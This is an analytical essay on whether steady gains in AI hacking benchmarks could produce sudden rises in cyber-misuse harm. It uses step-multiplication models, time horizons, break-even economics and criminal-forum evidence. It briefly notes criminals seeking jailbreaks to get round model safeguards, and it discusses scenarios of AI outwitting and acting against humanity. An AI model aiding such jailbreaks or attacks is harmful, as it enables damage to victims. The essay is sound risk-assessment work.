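# Can smooth AI capability trends hide sudden jumps in misuse? The evidence from cybersecurity

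## From a benchmark score to real damage

AI systems that write computer code can also find mistakes in it, including some that let intruders in. Government institutes and AI companies therefore test new systems on hacking tasks, and the scores have mostly risen steadily. Misuse is the deliberate use of such a system to do harm. People who study AI risk disagree about whether the harm from misuse will grow as steadily as the scores. Cybersecurity offers more evidence than most fields because brokers publish prices for hacking tools, security firms log the dates of attacks, and some victims report their losses.

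### One flaw, from discovery to repair

Suppose 4,000 clinics use the same program to book appointments. In January, an update introduces a mistake that, in rare circumstances, makes the program show patient records to someone who has no right to see them. This is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that could let someone make software do what it should not. For two months, nobody notices it and nobody is harmed.

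In March a criminal group finds the flaw. The clinics are still safe, since a vulnerability is "not yet an attack", as *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) puts it. The group spends three weeks building an *exploit*, a working program or input that takes advantage of the flaw, and on 10 April it copies the first clinic's records. The program's maker has no fix yet, which makes the flaw a *zero-day*. The maker learns of the theft on 24 April and publishes a *patch*, a corrected piece of the program, on 1 May.

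The patch protects only the clinics that install it. Half do so within a week, 600 are still running the old version in August, and the last one installs the patch the following February. During those nine months the flaw is an *n-day*, meaning that it is publicly known but still open wherever nobody has applied the fix. Every other criminal can also learn from the announcement that the old version has a flaw worth looking for. WannaCry, a wave of extortion attacks in May 2017, spread through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. High estimates of its cost reach $10 billion (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, *Global Cybercrime Damages*, 2026).

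*Time-to-exploit* is the number of days from a flaw's disclosure or patch to its first known use in an attack. For the booking program, the figure is minus 21 counted from the patch, because the attack came 21 days before the patch. If the criminals had learned of the flaw from the patch and attacked on 13 May, it would be plus 12.

Organisations define "zero-day" slightly differently. *Look What You Made Us Patch*, by Google threat analysts Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), defines it as a flaw that attackers used before a public patch existed. *Zero day attack*, from the US standards agency NIST, instead requires that the flaw was previously unknown. A clinic robbed on 28 April, when the maker knew of the flaw but had not yet fixed it, fits Google's definition but arguably not NIST's, so counts from different organisations are not always comparable.

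### What the tests measure

The simplest hacking tests are *capture-the-flag* puzzles. The organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately weak system, and whoever finds it passes. Researchers have borrowed many of these puzzles from human competitions, which vary widely in difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that placed in the top 3 percent of a contest for high-school students but solved nothing in a professional one.

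*Exploit-writing sets* start from flaws in real software. ExploitGym has 898 of them, drawn from ordinary applications, the engine that runs web pages in Chrome, and the core of the Linux operating system. The AI system is given an input that triggers the flaw and must turn it into an exploit that takes control of the target. Wang and colleagues can switch standard defences on or off for each flaw, and success rates fall substantially with the defences on, though not to zero. What counts as a success matters as much as the number of tasks. *ExploitBench* (2026) treats exploitation as "a ladder, not a single outcome", and notes that one widely used set, CyberGym, mainly counts a success when the model makes the program crash, which is a low rung on that ladder. Two models with the same score on different sets may therefore differ widely in ability.

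*Simulated networks*, or cyber ranges, are closer to a whole attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one called The Last Ones, which imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. But the ranges in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to the network.

Researchers often convert results into a *time horizon*, the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI assigns an expert completion time to each puzzle in a large set, records which ones a model solves, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, the estimated time horizon was 16 minutes, meaning it would solve about 80 percent of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. This estimate applies only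 to similar tasks and a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word-sized chunks in which models process text). Only a little over a third of the completion times were measured with experts doing the tasks, and the rest are estimates.

A smooth trend in capability usually means a horizon that doubles at regular intervals, which makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart. AISI says explicitly that such a line does not show when AI will reach any particular threshold or how its skills will carry over to defended systems. *Extending cyber task horizons* (2025) builds similar charts and says their purpose is legibility, not "definitive risk verdicts".

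### Score, success, profit, harm

Two quantities lie between a model's test score and real-world damage. One is the chance that an attacker using the model completes a whole attack, and the other is the profit the attacker can expect. All four quantities have different units and different causes, but public discussion often goes straight from the score to the damage.

An attack has several phases: the intruder must get in, move around, find something valuable, take or lock it, and collect the money. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the chances of the required phases together, with each chance assuming that the earlier phases worked. Ten phases at 80 percent each give about an 11 percent chance of completing the attack, and ten at 90 percent each give about 35 percent. Multiplication understates the attacker's chance of success when there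 are alternative ways to complete a phase. Two independent ways in, with chances of 30 and 40 percent, give a 58 percent chance of entry, and an attacker who can easily retry a failed phase has a higher chance still. Bengio and colleagues observe that most tests cover isolated skills rather than the full sequence.

Whether anyone bothers to attack is a matter of money, at least for criminals. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a deliberately simple model:

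value of an attack = (profit per exploited victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit

The model explains why criminals have mostly left little-used software alone. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not nearly a thousand times less, so attacking the smaller program may not be worth it. The *break-even point* is the attack cost that equals the expected payoff. Governments that hack to spy or sabotage weigh costs and benefits differently, and Carlini and colleagues leave them out.

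Society's loss is larger than the criminals' gain. A clinic that pays a ransom also pays investigators and lawyers, replaces computers and turns patients away. Lukosiute and colleagues estimate the worldwide total at roughly $500 billion a year: $200 billion that individuals lose directly, $200 billion in losses and clean-up for businesses, and $100 billion of further spending on defence. The total includes online fraud as well as hacking, and omits stolen trade secrets and damaged reputations. For any one kind of attack, Anterola and colleagues write the expected harm as

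expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

and an AI system could raise any of the three factors.

An invented example shows how weakly a benchmark score can be connected to real damage. Suppose an attack has ten phases and allows no retries. Each attempt costs the criminal $2,000, and each success earns the criminal $50,000 and costs society $200,000. Criminals make 1,000 attempts a year if the attack is profitable on average, and otherwise none. In the last column, they can launder the proceeds of only 20 successful attacks a year, and they stop when they reach that limit.

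| Success rate per phase | Chance of completing the attack | Expected profit per attempt | Yearly harm | Yearly harm with the laundering limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | −$1,951 | $0 | $0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | −$1,698 | $0 | $0 |
| 70% | 2.8% | −$588 | $0 | $0 |
| 80% | 10.7% | +$3,369 | $21 million | $4 million |
| 90% | 34.9% | +$15,434 | $70 million | $4 million |

The success rate per phase, which a good test might track, climbs by ten points a row. Harm stays at zero for three rows, then either rises sharply or rises slightly once and levels off. Other assumptions give different curves. If criminal groups differ widely in their costs, they pass their break-even points one after another and total harm rises gradually. If clinics use AI to close flaws faster, the chance of success may fall even as the models improve. The left-hand column could be the same in all of these cases,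 so we can't yet infer the shape of the harm from its smoothness alone.

Phishing, the sending of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money, shows how AI capability can improve without an immediate rise in damage. ChatGPT could write fluent messages from November 2022. Yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, found no notable rise in phishing reports to the FBI in 2023, and an industry group's count dropped abruptly that spring, when a provider of free web addresses shut down. Perhaps writing the messages was never the main difficulty. But Bengio and colleagues cite a threat report that phishing increased sharply in 2024, and they think AI very likely contributed. The lack of a rise in 2023 may therefore have been because attackers were slow to adopt AI.

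The trend in harm is also hard to measure. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, a small fraction of the worldwide estimate, which has a 90 percent range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A 20 percent rise would add $100 billion a year, but the total would still be well within that range. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to detect a gradual AI-driven increase directly.

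### What counts as sudden

Suppose yearly harm rises from $500 billion to a new level of $600 billion. The rise is 10 percent complete at $510 billion and 90 percent complete at $590 billion. It is *sudden* for a defender if harm goes from the first of these levels to the second in less than the defender's *response time*, the time it needs to adapt once it sees a change. Measuring between these levels leaves out the slow start and the long tail, which would otherwise make almost any rise look gradual.

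Under this definition, whether a change is sudden always depends on who has to respond to it. LastPass' *Zero day exploits* reports that Google found attackers using a flaw in its Chrome browser on 25 June 2025, sent out a temporary fix the next day and released a full patch on 30 June. If the two dates are two years apart, a browser maker working at that pace could find and patch a flaw more than a hundred times between them, so the change is gradual for it. A hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years will have replaced only about a fifth of them in that time, which makes the same change sudden for the hospital.

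Harm can rise suddenly without a break in the curve. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. The same distinction applies to harm, because a smooth S-shaped rise is sudden for anyone whose response time is longer than its steep part. Nobody knows the final level until the rise is over, so at $510 billion an observer cannot tell whether a tenth of the increase has happened or all of it. This definition of suddenness is therefore useful for judging past changes and stating forecasts precisely, but less useful for warning of a rise under way.

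Warning helps because it lets defenders start work before the harm begins. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the time between when defenders know of or anticipate a capability and when malicious actors can use it in practice an "adaptation buffer". A hospital with a two-year buffer has two more years to replace equipment, although in this example it would still be far from finished.

### Thresholds, trigger levels and uplift

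A *misuse threshold* is the level of capability beyond which a specific kind of attacker becomes able to do a specific kind of harm. An example is "Three people with ordinary programming skills can shut down a regional hospital network for a week." The description must specify both the attacker and the harm, so "The model is good at hacking" doesn't qualify.

A developer or government sets a *trigger level* in advance, below the misuse threshold, and must act when a model reaches it so that safeguards are ready before the threshold. Suppose the misuse threshold corresponds to a time horizon of 40 hours, horizons double every six months, and the safeguards take a year to build. The trigger must then be 10 hours or lower. If horizons instead double every three months, the trigger must be 2.5 hours or lower, because the safeguards still take a year.

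AI companies' safety policies commonly use the term "capability threshold", but its meaning varies. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) uses it for the performance at which new or more scalable hazards become feasible, which is close to a misuse threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a definition from the AI company Anthropic, in which the term means a level set in advance that signals more risk and a need for stronger safeguards. That is closer to a trigger. A reader who confuses the two meanings may think the danger has arrived when a company has only reached its first warning, or the reverse.

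*Uplift* is how much better an attacker does with an AI system than with the other tools available. If a group breaks into 12 of 100 test networks with ordinary software and 18 with an AI system added, the uplift is six networks, or 50%. Researchers measure it in *uplift studies*, which compare people who have the AI system with people who have, for example, only the internet. An AI system with a modest test score can give more uplift to attackers who have no other tools than a high-scoring system gives to attackers who already have good ones.

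### Three views

People who expect a sudden jump in damage argue, as *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* does, that skill can grow gradually while the ability that matters, such as reliably outwitting a defender, arrives within a short period. Others expect damage to rise gradually because attackers differ in skill, costs and targets and adopt new tools slowly, so they will cross that threshold at different times. A third view is that defenders will use the same systems to find and repair flaws first, and that the *offense-defense balance*, how much attackers gain from a change compared with defenders, will move little or even shift in the defenders' favour.

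## The view that gradual progress can cause sudden harm

In *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress*, published on LessWrong in January 2026, Lermen imagines an AI system that gains one IQ point a day. Within a fairly short period, it would go from sometimes outwitting people to reliably outwitting them. Lermen also draws a parallel with engines and horses. Engineers improved engines for two centuries, but 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

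Lermen was answering the argument, made by the philosopher Will MacAskill among others, that "sudden, sharp, large leaps in intelligence now look unlikely." But in the same passage, which *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* reproduces, MacAskill allows that AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years, so the two disagree less than the quotation suggests. Both are writing about AI systems that might act against humanity on their own. For misuse, the equivalent of an AI outwitting people is an AI completing an attack for a criminal.

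### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

The idea is older than today's models. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Particular abilities can still appear abruptly. For example, models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1 percent of the time, while a model with 13 billion got 8 percent right and one with 175 billion got 80 percent right.

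Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. They warned that harmful abilities might arrive in the same way and be hard to anticipate. In one of their experiments, a general-purpose language model was 63 percent accurate at predicting whether criminal defendants would reoffend, close to the 66 percent accuracy of COMPAS, a specialised tool with known racial biases. The model showed a similar bias, and nobody had set out to give it the ability to predict reoffending.

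Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, applied the idea to cybersecurity in June 2026. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, he argued that "straight lines on graphs don't preclude huge jumps in practical impact". He was replying to critics who had accused him and others of exaggerating the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced that April, because its benchmark scores lay close to the existing trend. Security fixes in the Firefox browser had risen from 25 in January to 423 in April. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had produced two fully working exploits for one version of Firefox, and Mythos Preview produced 181.

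These figures don't measure harm. The number of fixes is a count of repaired flaws, and it partly reflects how hard people were looking. The exploit counts don't include the number of attempts, so they give no success rate. Wiblin put the chance that people had overstated the model's abilities at 50 percent, and withdrew an earlier statement that it could "break into almost any computer on Earth". One reason was that a model may find serious flaws in a system but be unable to combine enough of them to get in.

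### A chain of 32 steps

That gap between doing the parts and doing the whole is the usual explanation for a jump. Suppose that all 32 steps in AISI's simulated corporate network are essential, that each succeeds with the same probability p whatever happened before, and that a single failure ends the attack. Then:

chance of completing the attack = p × p × … × p = p^32

The middle column of this table gives the result. In the right-hand column, the attacker can try each step up to three times, so a step fails only if all three tries fail.

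| Success rate per try | All 32 steps, one try each | All 32 steps, up to three tries each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | under 0.01% | 1.4% |
| 60% | under 0.01% | 12.0% |
| 70% | under 0.01% | 41.6% |
| 80% | 0.08% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 3.4% | 96.8% |
| 95% | 19.4% | 99.6% |
| 98% | 52.4% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 72.5% | over 99.9% |

With one try per step, raising the success rate per step from 50 to 80 percent makes almost no difference to the attacker, but raising it from 90 to 99 percent turns an attack that nearly always fails into one that usually works. AISI reports that Mythos Preview completed the simulated network in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In this simple model, those results correspond to success rates of 98.4 and 96.3 percent per step, a difference that a test of single steps could easily miss. Ten attempts are few, but AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's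 cyber capabilities* describes the same pattern, with "continued improvement" on capture-the-flag puzzles and "significant improvement" on multi-step simulations.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) rearrange the formula to find the longest chain of steps that a model completes half the time. The chain is about 7 steps long at 90 percent accuracy per step, 69 at 99 percent, and 693 at 99.9 percent. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore makes the chain ten times longer, even though progress appears to have ended on a test of single steps.

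If an attacker can retry failed steps, the jump still happens, but at a lower success rate per try. With three tries per step, the chance of completing the attack climbs from 12 to 77 percent as the success rate per try rises from 60 to 80 percent. An attacker with one try per step almost never completes the attack in that range. An attacker can also repeat the whole attack on other victims. With one try per step and 100 similar victims, the chance of at least one success is about 8 percent when each step works 80 percent of the time, and 97 percent when each works 90 percent of the time. Tests with a fixed budget may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker can do. AISI's *Are AI evaluations keeping pace with agent performance on cyber tasks?* raises this concern about evaluators' limits on how long a model can work.

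Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) had earlier used the same multiplication to dispute claims of sudden abilities. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, they argued that the jump in arithmetic came from all-or-nothing scoring. If a sum counts as correct only when every digit is right, accuracy is roughly p^L, where p is the chance of getting each digit right and L is the length of the answer. When they scored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, the improvement was smooth. When they asked more questions, they found that small models that had seemed unable to do the task occasionally succeeded. By this reasoning, if the answers have three digits, the 8 and 80 percent accuracy that Ganguli and colleagues reported would correspond to about 43 and 93 percent per digit.

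Schaeffer and colleagues make the jumps less mysterious, but not harmless. All-or-nothing scoring accurately describes the payoff of some attacks, because a criminal who completes 31 of 32 steps may have nothing to sell, whereas a student can get partial credit for two correct digits out of three. Their result is more encouraging about the chance of warning, since anyone who measures success per step could see the rise coming.

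Some jumps may remain even under gentler scoring. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including French-English translation, on which researchers found a sharp rise even with partial credit. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes a finding by Du and colleagues that continuous scores "cannot eliminate the observed tipping point". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The argument about misuse doesn't depend on how this is resolved, because multiplication alone can produce a steep rise from smooth improvement.

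### If the steps are not independent

Real steps are not independent, so the attacker's chances can be better or worse than those in the table. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this lack of independence in a footnote about their own model.

Some targets are easier than others. Suppose that each step succeeds 99 percent of the time on half of all networks and 91 percent of the time on the other half. The average is 95 percent, for which the table gives a 19 percent chance of completing the attack, but 39 percent of attacks would succeed because the easy networks contribute most of the successes. Across all targets, the rise in completed attacks therefore starts earlier and is less steep. In the extreme case, one ability determines whether all 32 steps succeed, so the attack succeeds as often as a single step does and the number of steps does not make the rise steeper.

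Retries may help much less than the table implies, because a model that fails once often fails again for the same reason. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated test runs by METR, a research organisation that measures AI time horizons. In 83 percent of cases, all of a model's runs at a task had the same result, compared with about 60 percent expected if the runs were independent. If a model succeeds at 80 percent of tries, but half of its failures are on steps it can't do at all, three tries per step would raise its chance of completing the attack to only about 3 percent, rather than 77.

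This result also offers some support for the sudden view. If a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails a given task, that task may go from impossible to routine within a few model releases, even though the average over many tasks rises slowly.

Steps can also become harder as part of a longer task. In four experiments on two openly available reasoning models, Zhao doubled the number of steps requested, and accuracy on the same opening steps fell each time. Sinha and colleagues gave models the simple task of adding up numbers from a list and found that accuracy fell over many turns, even when the researchers supplied an error-free history. Mistakes in the history made it fall further, though models that reason before answering largely avoided this extra loss. In a strict chain, the first mistake ends the attack, so the effect of earlier mistakes matters mainly to an attacker who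 retries. A success rate measured in short tests will therefore tend to be too high for a long attack, and the jump will come later than the formula predicts.

### The last missing component

One weak ability can also keep an attack out of reach while the others improve. For example, an AI system might have a 50 percent chance of completing each of four phases of an attack and a 1 percent chance of completing the fifth. The whole attack would then succeed 0.06 percent of the time. If the four improve to 95 percent and the fifth doesn't change, the success rate is still only 0.8 percent, and a record of completed attacks would show little of the improvement. If the fifth then rises to 60 percent, the attack succeeds 49 percent of the time. The same improvement to the fifth phase at the beginning would have raised the success rate to less than 4 percent.

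Lermen concludes that a long delay in one dangerous ability may be little comfort, because the other abilities will be more advanced by the time it arrives. The delay does give people time to study the abilities that already exist, but Lermen doubts that they would know what to do with what they learned.

A bottleneck can disappear without a broad improvement in skill. On Sinha and colleagues' adding task, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps when it had to answer directly, while R1, a version that reasons first, completed more than 100. Wiblin's breakdown of the Firefox figures suggests that a new harness (the software that directs a model's work) and a new model contributed separately to the rise in fixes. Monthly fixes rose from about 25 to about 65 when people combined Opus 4.6 with the new harness, and reached 423 only after Mythos Preview replaced Opus 4.6.

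This argument is weaker for misuse than for an AI system that acts alone. People can supply what the system lacks, so a skilled group may already be using AI for four phases and doing the fifth by hand. Automating the fifth phase saves that group labour, but it makes a bigger difference to attackers who couldn't do that phase themselves. Some bottlenecks also lie outside the software, such as a limit on how much money criminals can launder.

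Improvements in the other abilities go unnoticed only if everyone looks just at completed attacks. Anyone who tested the five phases separately would have seen four of them approach 95 percent, and could have warned that completing an attack now depended on the fifth. But this requires a correct list of the phases, and Lermen suspects there are many dangerous abilities that nobody is tracking. The reoffending experiment supports that worry, since nobody would have found the ability without thinking to look for it.

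### How steep the rise is, and how fast progress comes

The argument so far does not show that the jump would be quick in calendar time. In Lermen's chess example, taken from Andy Jones of Anthropic, chess programs improved by 50 Elo points a year for four decades. A grandmaster could expect to win 90 percent of games against a computer in 2000, and to lose 90 percent ten years later.

Elo is the rating system that chess players use. The difference between two ratings gives the stronger player's expected score, with a draw counting as half a win:

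expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−rating lead / 400))

An expected score of 90 percent requires a lead of about 382 points. A program that starts 382 points behind must therefore gain about 763 points, which takes about 15 years at 50 points a year. After ten years it would have gained 500 points, and the grandmaster would still score about 34 percent. Draws would lengthen the time needed to win 90 percent of games outright, since that requires a lead of at least 382 points.

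The pace is about right. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) lists the best program's rating as 2902 in 2006 and 3558 in 2020, a gain of 47 points a year. These ratings come largely from games between programs, so they are only roughly comparable with human ones. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes regular progress from 1984 to 2018, except for a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary gains. That jump could explain part of the difference between 10 and 15 years. Over either period, the change was slow, even for a hospital that replaces its scanners every ten years.

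A longer contest gives a steeper curve. Suppose the two sides play 101 games without draws, and whoever wins the majority takes the match. The program's chance of winning the match rises from 10 to 90 percent with a gain of only about 90 points, or less than two years of progress. Winning such a match is closer to what Lermen means by reliably outwitting people. An S-shaped curve can therefore describe a change that takes 15 years or one that takes two. Whether the change counts as sudden depends on how steep the curve is relative to the pace of progress.

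Time horizons can be used to estimate how steeply an AI system's success rate on a task rises. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's results roughly fit a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need for the task. If time horizons double every seven months, a task that a model completes half the time will reach 80 percent success about a year later and 90 percent after about two years. By the same formula, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 4.4 doublings, or 31 months.

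A 31-month rise is much slower than the table of 32 steps might suggest. If reliability per step rose by one percentage point each month, the attack with one try per step would go from 10 to 90 percent success in under seven months. But in Ord's model the failure rate halves at regular intervals, for example from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, so each additional percentage point of reliability takes longer to gain. The number of steps then affects only when the rise happens. An attack with 320 steps would become feasible about two years later than one with 32, and its rise would also take 31 months.

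Retries shorten the rise. If the failure rate per try halves every seven months, allowing three independent tries per step would shorten the rise to about 10 months. Retries would help less if the tries tended to fail together.

The measured curve is somewhat flatter than Ord's, which assumes a constant failure rate. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that models' 80 percent time horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons, compared with about three times under Ord's assumption. At the paper's doubling time of 207 days, going from 50 to 80 percent success would therefore take 14 to 18 months instead of 11. Ord has since concluded that failure rates probably decline as a task goes on. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, would produce the same curve, so the curve alone is not enough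 to determine which explanation is correct. If the mixture explanation is right, a particular attack could become reliable faster than the average curve suggests.

The pace has also increased. In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons on its hacking tasks were doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. With a constant failure rate, the rise from 10 to 90 percent would take 36 months at the slower pace and 21 at the faster one. Twenty-one months is enough for a developer that needs a year to build safeguards, if it starts early, but far too short for the hospital. Whether it is enough for software makers depends on how long patches take to reach users.

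Criminals may attack even when their chance of success is below 10 percent. If each attempt costs $2,000 and each success brings in $50,000, as in the earlier example, an attack breaks even at a 4 percent chance of success. In the chain of 32 steps with one try each, this requires a success rate of about 90.4 percent per step. On average, the attack loses money at 90 percent per step and makes a profit at 91 percent.

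## The view that harm will rise as gradually as capability

Each break-even point applies to one criminal group and one kind of target. There are many groups and far more targets, so the break-even points are unlikely to all fall in the same month. People who expect harm to rise gradually also argue that attackers take time to adopt new tools and that breaking in is only part of their work.

The best-known statement of the gradual view is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It treats inventing AI methods, building useful products and spreading those products through the economy as separate stages. Electric power barely affected productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and their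 work around it. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that there is "no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts".

They don't apply this argument to misuse. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the same institute in May 2026, they write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their argument about misuse relies on defence instead, and they don't expect the transition to be "smooth by default". Anyone who cites the 2025 essay as a forecast of gradual misuse therefore needs separate evidence that attackers are slow too.

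Hacking may also lack one of the constraints that the essay describes. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, while self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Hacking is closer to chess, since a model can practise on copies of software. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, cites this tight loop between training and use as a reason AI's effects on cybersecurity may be among the earliest and largest.

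### How criminals have adopted AI

The best evidence of slow adoption comes from criminals' own conversations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) draws on an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. It found plenty of interest in AI but no sign, up to mid-2026, that AI had transformed the technical side of cybercrime. Most criminals on these forums already relied on ready-made tools and rented services, so a lack of programming skill was not holding them back. Beginners got little from AI coding assistants, and skilled users mostly saved time on routine work.

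Use of Anthropic's Claude for coding spread widely on the forums from January 2026, but beginners still complained that they couldn't produce anything useful. Others announced finished programs and later complained that they couldn't make money from them. Forum users also found it hard to get jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that worked for more than a week. Criminal ventures have no outside investors to fund them through failed experiments.

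Open forums don't show what governments and closed criminal groups are doing. Hughes and colleagues argue that a real breakthrough elsewhere would probably have produced a visible market for tools on the forums. That is plausible for tools people want to sell, but less so for an advantage a group wants to keep to itself. The timing also weakens the argument that criminals adopt new tools slowly, since forum users took up Claude for coding at about the same time as legitimate software companies did. Criminals may have been slow before mainly because earlier tools did little for them.

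Analysts disagree about which attackers will benefit most from AI. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jiwon Lim expects moderately resourced groups to gain the most. These groups know enough to check an AI system's work but previously lacked the staff to operate at scale. Less skilled attackers often can't recognise the system's mistakes. The security firm CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by AI-using groups in 2025 than in 2024, but Lim notes that most used existing techniques. Lim concludes that AI is changing the threat "more incrementally than the headlines suggest".

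Part of that reassurance is out of date. Lim pointed out that only selected companies could use Claude Mythos Preview, but in June 2026 Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with added safeguards, as it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

*The Myths of Mythos*, James Lewis's article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, divides attackers into leading cyber powers, advanced criminals and everyone else. Lewis expects AI to add only marginally to the losses caused by the first two groups, because they already succeed so often. Governments also hold back from destructive attacks for fear of escalation, which better hacking tools don't remove. But Lewis expects the third group to benefit most, and predicts a "surge in cybercrime" as more criminals find and use flaws faster than defenders can repair them. Lewis therefore gives reasons to think that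 the rise in harm will be limited, but not that it will be slow.

The two forecasts differ on how much expertise an attacker will still need. If people must check the model's work, moderately skilled groups will benefit first and beginners later, so harm will rise more gradually. If the model works reliably without supervision, a much larger group could begin attacking at about the same time.

### After the break-in

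Getting into a network is often easier than what follows. In *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, Elze (2026) argues that most intruders still get in through stolen passwords, phishing, exposed equipment and known flaws, and that any sophisticated techniques usually come later. Each phase after entry, such as moving through the network or getting paid, gives defenders another chance to stop the attack.

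Moving through a network may not hold attackers back for long. Mythos Preview got through AISI's simulated network in most attempts, although nobody was defending the network. Getting paid depends much more on other people. In 2025, claimed attacks with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, rose by 50 percent. The share of victims who paid fell from about 63 percent to 28 percent, according to figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis in TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. If these figures are right, about a third fewer victims paid, because 1.5 × 28 / 63 is about 0.67. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports that the median payment rose more than fourfold, to $59,556, and that total revenue hardly changed.

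The share of extortion victims who paid reached a new low in the second quarter of 2026 among clients of Coveware, a firm that helps victims respond to extortion. Only 15 percent paid when criminals had stolen data without locking any files, according to Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026).

These figures are good evidence that more attacks don't necessarily bring in more money, but weaker evidence about harm, because a victim that refuses to pay still has to recover. If attacks rise by half while criminals' revenue stays flat, society's losses may still rise considerably. Low revenue should eventually discourage some criminals, but it evidently didn't prevent the increase in 2025.

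Criminals also have to launder money, run servers, deal with customers and avoid arrest. Hughes and colleagues describe this "boring" work as a major obstacle to growth, especially when police and internet companies try to make it harder. Using a commercial chatbot also gives police another place to look for evidence. But the researchers found that administration and automation were among the areas where AI made the most difference, so part of this obstacle may shrink as models improve.

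### The small share of flaws that attackers use

Most published vulnerabilities never appear in a known attack. The most recent figures come from *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report for the security firm VulnCheck. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its list of those used in known attacks, equal to 1.4 percent of the number published in that period and down from a peak of 2.7 percent in the second half of 2023. Publications rose by 45 percent from the previous six months, while additions to the list rose by only 10 percent.

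This ratio only approximates the share of vulnerabilities that attackers ever use, because the 495 include flaws published in earlier years and attackers may yet use many of the newest ones. When publications rise quickly, the ratio falls for a while even if attackers eventually use the same share of each year's flaws. But a comparison that allows for this delay also supports the gradual view. Attackers used about 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025.

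The count also depends on who keeps the list, and every list omits attacks that nobody detects. For 2025, VulnCheck added 884 exploited flaws to its list, while the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, added 245, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026). CIO Dive, reporting on VulnCheck's data for that year, said that less than 1 percent of vulnerabilities were exploited.

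AI-assisted discovery has not yet changed this. Garrity identified 1,061 published flaws that people had found with AI's help, and attackers had used 14 of them (1.3 percent). This suggests that a large rise in discoveries need not produce an equally large rise in attacks. But many of these discoveries came from people who report flaws so that software makers can fix them, and attackers would choose different flaws.

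The share is also small because some flaws have not been worth attacking so far. In Carlini and colleagues' model, cheaper exploits would make some of these neglected flaws profitable, so the share could rise. The small share also does not show that harm is spread evenly, because a single flaw in software that many organisations use can cause enormous damage, as happened with WannaCry.

### Jumps created by scoring

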